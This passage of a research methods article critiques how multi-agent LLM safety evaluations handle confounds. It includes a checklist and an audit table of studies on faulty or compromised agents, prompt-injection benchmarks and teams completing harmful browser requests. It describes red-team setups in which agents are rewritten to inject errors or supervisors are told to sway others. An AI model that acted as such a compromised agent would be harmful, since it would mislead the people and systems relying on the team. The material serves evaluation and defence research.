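| 0 | 202 | 404 |
| 0.25 | 155 | 310 |
| 0.5 (as in the example) | 108 | 216 |

Pairing nearly halves the number of runs needed in the last row. It saves the most runs when some requests are far riskier than others for any team, and none when all requests are equally risky. The evaluator gets this saving only if the analysis accounts for the pairing, as the regression does through its task term.

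Repeating the same requests helps less than adding new ones. Miller gives an example in which questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of a model's average score by a third, whereas doubling the number of questions cuts it in half. No number of repeats in this example would remove more than two-thirds of the variance. Repeating some requests is still worthwhile, because otherwise the evaluator cannot tell an unstable team from one whose behaviour depends on the task.

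### A 2×2×2 study of twelve collaboration designs

*LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, June 2026) reports an experiment within a factorial framework. The framework's three factors are authority (centralised or decentralised), roles (identical or specialised) and dynamics (cooperative or adversarial). The outcome is the quality of a software design, scored from 1 to 5, so the study is an example of method and has no direct bearing on safety.

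The researchers did several things well. All 12 designs faced the same eight tasks, with five repetitions of each. Three language models scored every result, and the researchers compared designs with paired tests. They also wrote down four hypotheses beforehand and reported that the results refuted two of them and only partly supported the others. (Twelve designs, eight tasks and five repetitions make 480 runs, while the paper counts 520.)

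However, the experiment is not a full factorial. The 12 designs do not fill the eight cells evenly, and the researchers list exploring more of the cells as future work. They rank the designs and test selected pairs, but do not estimate the effect of authority, roles or dynamics, or any interaction. Other things also change from design to design:

- A single agent writes some of the designs, while others involve a leader and three specialists.
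- The number of rounds ranges from one to five.
- Some teams use only Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others add gpt-oss-120b as a reviewer.

Two designs with an adversarial reviewer show how much this matters. One reviewer could only accept or reject, and its team came eighth with a score of 4.43. The other demanded complete rewrites over up to five rounds, and its team came first with 4.64. This 0.21-point gap is more than three times the 0.06-point gap between the accept-or-reject team and a similar team with a cooperative reviewer. The measured effect of "adversarial dynamics" would therefore depend on which prompt represents it.

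The choice of design accounts for 64% of the variation in scores, but only 14.5% when the three designs that merge separate drafts are excluded. Those three failed largely because the merging agent received about 25,000 tokens and wrote only about 5,000. Their failure therefore mostly reflects one agent's output length and provides little evidence about decentralised authority.

The winner is also less certain than the paper states. The paper reports that all three scoring models rank the rewrite team first, but in the published scores only Claude Opus 4.6 does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks it second and gpt-oss-120b ranks it fourth.

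A full factorial design would have needed fewer runs. Its eight cells would use the same models, team size and number of rounds. Running each cell five times on each of the eight tasks would take 320 runs, and each main effect could then be estimated by comparing 160 runs with the other 160. The remaining weakness would be having only eight tasks, since repeating a task does not add new ones.

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a less demanding remedy. Its main comparison varied the agents' personas as well as their models, so it was hard to attribute differences in the results to communication structure alone. The researchers therefore added a 2×2 experiment that crossed personas with communication structure on one model.

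### Reporting checklist

A report on a multi-agent safety evaluation should include:

1. The harm that counts, the rule for scoring a run, and the effect the evaluation set out to measure.
2. A table of all conditions with team size, edges, density, mean degree and mediation, counting any relay or orchestrator.
3. The correlations between these factors, and a list of effects that the design cannot separate.
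4. The wiring rule, the number of graphs drawn under it, and the graphs themselves.
5. The number of tasks, runs per task and runs per graph in each condition, with the harm rate in unconnected teams of the same sizes.
6. The number and positions of any compromised agents.
7. Tokens and messages allowed and used, and the realised network.
8. Model versions, dates, the order of runs, and any runs excluded or repeated.
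9. The regression model, with intervals that allow for shared tasks and graphs, and the effects in percentage points.
10. The smallest main effect and the smallest interaction that the design could detect.
11. The outcome of every run, so that others can repeat the analysis.

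## Check published comparisons and benchmarks for confounds

Few published studies report every item on that checklist, but readers can often work out team sizes, links and budgets from a paper's appendix. They can then check whether a confound could have produced the whole result by itself. If so, the claim may still be true but needs other evidence. Otherwise, the confound narrows the claim, for instance from "star networks are more dangerous" to "this star network did more harm on these tasks".

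Kim and colleagues tried hard to hold prompts, tools and compute constant across 260 configurations, which combine up to nine models, six benchmarks and five designs. They measured task success, not harm. The average effect of using a team instead of a single agent ranged from +80.8% on financial analysis to −70.0% on a planning game.

### Team sizes that change with the design

Each design in the main grid has only one team size.

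| Design | Agents | Links between agents | Average turns | Turns by the fitted law | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 1 | 0 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 3 | 0 | 11.4 | 23.6 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 3 | 3 | 26.1 | 23.6 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 4 | 3 | 27.7 | 36.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 4 | More than 3 | 44.3 | 36.4 | 45.2% |

The hybrid appears to have four agents, because it adds messages between workers to the centralised design and the paper's regression covers one to four agents. Both four-agent designs have an orchestrator and the other three designs do not, so the grid cannot separate the effect of a fourth agent from the effect of an orchestrator.

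The fitted law in the table describes how the number of turns, or exchanges of reasoning and response, grows with team size n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Kim and colleagues fitted the law to averages for whole designs. They conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four agents. But the two designs with three agents average 11.4 and 26.1 turns, and team size cannot explain that more than twofold difference. They report that the law accounts for 97% of the variation. When applied to the five averages in the table, it accounts for about 66%, so they must have grouped the data differently for the fit.

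The paper's own cost formulas suggest a different cause. In every team design, model calls are proportional to team size n when the number of rounds is fixed. Three decentralised agents taking three steps in each of three rounds would use 27 turns, close to the observed 26.1. Ten such agents would use 90, but the law predicts 157. The steep exponent probably reflects the switch between designs with different numbers of rounds, a confound that would make the law invalid as a claim about team size.

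Kim and colleagues also ran a separate sweep that avoids this problem by testing the same designs with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of three or four. Decentralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. The sweep covers only two models from one company, but it is better evidence about team size than the 260 configurations in the main grid.

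#### Agents that the stated size leaves out

The problem is harder to see in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024). The paper introduced MacNet, a framework in which agents improve a draft as it moves through a network of one-way links. It reported that quality follows an S-shaped curve as the network grows from 1 to 64 nodes. The experiments mainly used GPT-3.5, so the scores themselves are now of historical interest.

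MacNet places one agent on each node and a critic agent on each link, so two networks with the same number of nodes can have very different numbers of agents. Each link also needs at least two rounds of interaction.

| Nodes | Agents in a chain | Agents in a mesh | Minimum rounds in a chain | Minimum rounds in a mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 16 | 31 | 136 | 30 | 240 |
| 64 | 127 | 2,080 | 126 | 4,032 |

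The "over a thousand agents" in the paper's abstract describes the 64-node mesh. A chain with the same number of nodes has 127.

The paper also compares stars and trees as if they had equal density. But when a network ends in several nodes, the software adds a final node to collect their drafts. This adds six links to a seven-node star, for a total of 12, and four to a seven-node binary tree, for a total of 10. The added node also affects the comparison between networks that branch out and their reversed versions, because a star whose links all point towards the hub already ends in one node and needs no extra agents.

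The evidence that density helps is weak even before any correction. In networks of about four nodes, average quality was 0.608 for the chain, 0.614 across the star and tree, and 0.616 across the three denser types. One of those denser types, a layered network, had the lowest score of all (0.563).

The growth in quality is more convincing, because the researchers compared it with majority voting that used the same number of model calls, and voting improved performance by only 0.9%. Despite the confound, the results still support a narrower scaling claim, that quality rose and then levelled off as nodes, critics and rounds increased together. It is doubtful that other systems follow the same curve. Kim and colleagues cite a survey that found no universal pattern, and *Cognitive Cells* (2026), which proposes a framework for populations of small models, describes the quantitative evidence on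 scale as mixed.

### Gains and losses without any messages

The independent teams in Kim and colleagues' study come close to an unconnected baseline, which changes the meaning of both extreme results.

| Design | Financial analysis | Planning game |
|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Decentralised | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Centralised | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% |

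On financial analysis, centralised teams beat the lone agent by 28 percentage points, but teams that exchanged no messages beat it by 20. The orchestrator and communication therefore account for at most 8 points. Some of the 20 points may come from the scoring, since graders used expert rubrics and three answers joined together have more chances to satisfy a rubric than one.

The −70.0% on the planning game came from the independent teams, so communication cannot have caused it. The communicating teams scored 11 to 18 points higher than the independent ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses on this game to needless coordination, citing a centralised team that split a three-step crafting task among three agents. Needless coordination may explain why centralised teams did worse than a lone agent, but independent teams did worse still. Their loss more likely came from joining the agents'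 outputs without choosing among them.

The budgets may not have been equal either. The paper states that all designs used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But it also gives the number of successes per 1,000 tokens, and dividing the success rates by these figures implies that teams used between 1.3 and 4.8 times as many tokens as the lone agent. The appendix also lists higher step limits for teams, with up to 27 steps for a decentralised team and 45 for the workers in a centralised one, compared with 10 for a lone agent. Extra compute could account for part of the gain on financial analysis. It probably doesn't explain the losses on the planning game, since more compute rarely makes a team worse.

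The results still support a claim about whole designs. On the same tasks, with the same models, the choice of design made a large difference to success, and no design was best everywhere.

### Measures with one value per design

Kim and colleagues wanted to explain these differences with measurable properties of coordination instead of labels such as "centralised". Their regression uses overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification. But each property has a single value per design, which they applied to every model and benchmark, so the properties carry no more information than the labels.

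Some of the regression's predictors also overlap. Overhead is the percentage by which a team's turns exceed the lone agent's, and efficiency is the success rate divided by relative turns, so efficiency already contains the outcome the regression is meant to predict. Counting team size and the product of redundancy and team size, seven terms in the regression depend on the design alone. Five designs allow only four independent comparisons, so no analysis can estimate seven separate effects. The regression therefore can't support the paper's claim that redundancy gives larger teams a small benefit. The paper also reports low collinearity among its predictors, which is hard to reconcile with one value per design.

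The researchers found several other weaknesses through robustness checks. When they accounted for peculiarities shared by all results on the same benchmark, the p-value for their finding that tool-heavy tasks penalise inefficient teams rose from 0.002 to 0.205. They now describe that finding as a directional pattern.

The paper presents "capability saturation" as its most robust result, meaning that adding agents stops helping once a lone agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. But the coefficient that passed the checks (0.250, p = 0.004) shows only that success is higher where a lone agent does well. Saturation is an interaction between the lone agent's success and the number of agents, and its p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105. A related interaction with error amplification did pass (p = 0.030), but it cannot be separated from other differences between the designs.

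The 45% threshold is also imprecise. It is a ratio of two coefficients, 0.040/0.236, and the 95% interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155. In the regression's standardised units, the threshold estimate is 0.17, but uncertainty in the first coefficient alone gives a range of −0.31 to 0.66.

The regression correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations held out from fitting, but these came from the same benchmarks as the configurations used to fit it. For each of three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid design would do best, but a centralised or decentralised team did better.

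#### Seventeen times the errors, or one-fifth more

The figure of most interest to a safety evaluator is error amplification. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These numbers come from an analysis of tokens in the agents' logs, which estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause. A second measure divides a team's rate of failed tasks by the lone agent's. The paper puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the overall success rates give slightly lower values:

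| Design | Amplification from logs | Failed tasks relative to a lone agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The lone agent failed 53% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would score only 1.87 on the second measure. The decentralised teams failed least often, although their log-based figure is nearly twice the centralised one. It is also unclear what the 17.2 represents, because independent agents do not coordinate and the paper's error breakdown lists their coordination failure rate as 0%.

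In the regression, log-based amplification had no detectable effect of its own on success (p = 0.658). Based on the success rates, these independent teams failed about 18% more often than a lone agent. The "17 times" figure therefore does not mean that unconnected teams produce 17 times as many wrong or harmful results.

### Structures represented by different frameworks

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested which team structure loses the least performance when one agent makes mistakes. They either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it introduced subtle errors, or inserted errors into its messages. Averaged over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, scores out of 100 fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. The researchers therefore recommend hierarchical designs.

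Two existing software frameworks stood in for each structure:

| Structure | Framework | Agents | Faulty share | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | 5 | 20% | All four |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | 3 | 33% | Code only |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | 50% | All four |
| Flat | SPP | 2 to 5 | 20% to 50% | Code only |
| Hierarchical | MAD | 3 | 33% | All four |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | 25% | All four |

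Team size, roles, instructions and the share of faulty agents all change along with the network structure. Camel has two agents joined by a single link, and SPP is one model playing several personas.

The mix of tasks matters too, because faulty agents did far more damage in code (22.6 points) than in maths (9.9), text evaluation (5.4) or translation (4.7). If every framework lost exactly these amounts, structure would have no effect, yet averaging by framework would show a loss of 16.6 points for the linear and flat structures and 10.6 for the hierarchical one. Averaging within each task first would avoid this bias, but not the others.

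An experiment in the same paper shows how much a framework's instructions can affect its score. Self-collaboration scored 76.2 on code without errors and 43.3 with an agent rewritten to be faulty. Telling the agents that they could challenge one another's work raised the score to 70.7, with the same graph and number of agents. That 27-point gain is larger than the 18-point gap between the best and worst structures. Differences in instructions could therefore have produced the whole ranking, so it doesn't establish that hierarchy itself makes teams resilient.

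Huang and colleagues suggest that a higher-level agent in their hierarchical teams can notice a wrong answer because it sees several answers to the same subtask. Evaluators could test this directly, since a linear team could have the same advantage if two coders worked on each problem before passing it on.

The researchers also moved the fault to a different agent within the same framework. In Camel, code scores were 25.3 with a faulty task-giver and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, they were 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. This is a fairer comparison, but with 164 problems, gaps of 4 to 5 points could easily be due to chance.

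Later studies, such as *NetSafe* and Hagag and colleagues' comparison of twelve team designs, used more controlled teams, but some benchmarks still rely on frameworks to represent structures. MASpi, for example, runs prompt-injection attacks against seven frameworks, according to Hagag and colleagues. Its results can help someone choose among those seven, but using them to rank structures would have the same flaw.

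### What test frameworks let a user vary

A flexible framework allows controlled comparisons but does not guarantee them. Two such frameworks are ORBIT, described earlier, and the one *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) uses to study moral judgements.

| Factor | MAEBE | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Yes | Yes |
| Links | Ring-style discussion or star, with room for others | Any directed graph |
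| Instructions and models | Yes, for each agent | Yes, for each agent |
| What agents can see | Whether they see one another's messages | Six settings, including whether an agent sees the user's goal |
| Compromised agents | A supervisor told to change the others' answers | Number, position and timing |

In the MAEBE experiments, six agents rated 90 moral statements on a seven-point scale. In the "round-robin" version, they took turns in a shared chat for four rounds. Every agent could read every message, so the communication graph was complete, with 15 links. The star version added a supervisor and removed the shared chat, which left seven agents and six links. The supervisor also tried to bring the others to agreement. A difference in results between the two versions could come from the extra agent, the change in links, or the supervisor's efforts to reach agreement.

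Other parts of the study have better controls. Erisken and colleagues told models they belonged to a group even when testing them alone, so the instructions did not differ. They also compared mixed teams with the average of the same six models' separate answers, which serves as an unconnected team. Ratings after discussion often differed from this average and tended to be more extreme. But the lone models answered only once, so some of the shift could come from the teams having four rounds to reconsider. Readers can measure the effect of the supervisor's instructions by comparing the star with a hostile supervisor to the ordinary star, since the graph and team size are the same.

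An evaluator can use ORBIT for almost every step described so far. The graph is written in a configuration file, so the evaluator could run a ring of 5, 10 and 20 identical agents, hide or show the request, and move a compromised agent between positions. The evaluator has to supply the wiring rule, because ORBIT's ready-made stars and meshes differ in roles and number of agents as well as wiring.

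The published comparison uses these ready-made teams. It gives the following percentages of 100 harmful browser requests that each team completed:

| Model | Lone agent | Star | Star with shared memory | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17 | 36 | 34 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

For Qwen, going from a lone agent to a star added 19 points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 31. If runs with unfinished harmful actions also count, the gap is wider, with 42% for the lone agent and 77% for the star. Hagag and colleagues attribute the 19 points to "topology alone", but the star also adds at least one agent, an orchestrator and a division of labour. The result supports the narrower claim that this team design made Qwen more dangerous on these tasks. Adding shared memory to the star is a cleaner comparison, because it changes what agents can see without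 changing the graph. It made little difference for Qwen.

ORBIT's tests of defences have a different confound, because GPT-4o judged the undefended runs and GPT-4.1 judged the defended ones. Four defences each reduced Qwen's rate in the star from 36% to between 7% and 10%. In a separate check, two judges agreed on 92.5% of decisions. Disagreement on that scale could change the size of the reduction but is unlikely to account for a drop of 26 points or more.

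Cost is not a major obstacle to a fuller design. Fifty runs of one four-issue coding task in ORBIT cost $40.76 on average. At that price, the 3,600 runs of the 18-cell design in the previous section would cost about $2,900, and somewhat more if larger teams use more tokens.

### The audit table

In the table below, "matched" means that a factor was the same in the conditions being compared, and "partly" means that this was true for some of the comparisons. "Dose" is the number, share and position of compromised agents or channels, and a dash means that the comparison had none. The verdict applies to the study's main claim about structure or size.

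| Study | Sizes per structure | Edges matched | Roles matched | Information matched | Dose matched | Verdict | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, five designs | One | No | No | No | – | Narrowed | The best design depends on the task and model |
| Kim and colleagues, law for turns | One | No | No | No | – | Overturned | Five particular designs took different numbers of turns |
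| Kim and colleagues, sweep of sizes | Five | No | Partly | Partly | – | Narrowed | For two Gemini models, the best size depends on the model and design |
| Huang and colleagues | One or two, in different frameworks | No | No | No | No | Overturned | Teams built with six frameworks lose different amounts when one agent is faulty |
| *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* | Seven | No | Yes | Yes | – | Narrowed | Quality levels off as nodes, critics and rounds grow together |
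| Erisken and colleagues | One | No | No | No | – | Narrowed | Group discussion can change models' moral ratings |
| Hagag and colleagues, ORBIT browser test | One | No | No | Partly | – | Narrowed | One star design made Qwen complete more harmful tasks |
| Hagag and colleagues, twelve team designs | One, except for the star | No | Partly | No | – | Narrowed | A team's whole design changes how much harm a model does, in no fixed order |
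| *NetSafe* | One, except for the star | No | Yes | Yes | Number only | Overturned | The damage from a faulty agent depends on the graph and its position together |
| *MESA* | One | No | Yes | Yes | No | Narrowed | Corrupting one channel does more damage in a one-way chain than in a mesh |
| Flint and colleagues | Many, in complete graphs only | No | Yes | Yes | – | Stands | A group's choice can change with its size when any agent can meet any other |
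| Passaro and colleagues | Four | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stands | Compromised agents can overturn an agreement with the smallest numbers from the best-connected positions |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Nine in complete graphs, fewer in others | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | Stands | On maths problems, the variety of answers levels off when every agent reads all the others |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | One | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Narrowed | With equal edges, the arrangement of links affects agreement, in a direction that depends on memory |
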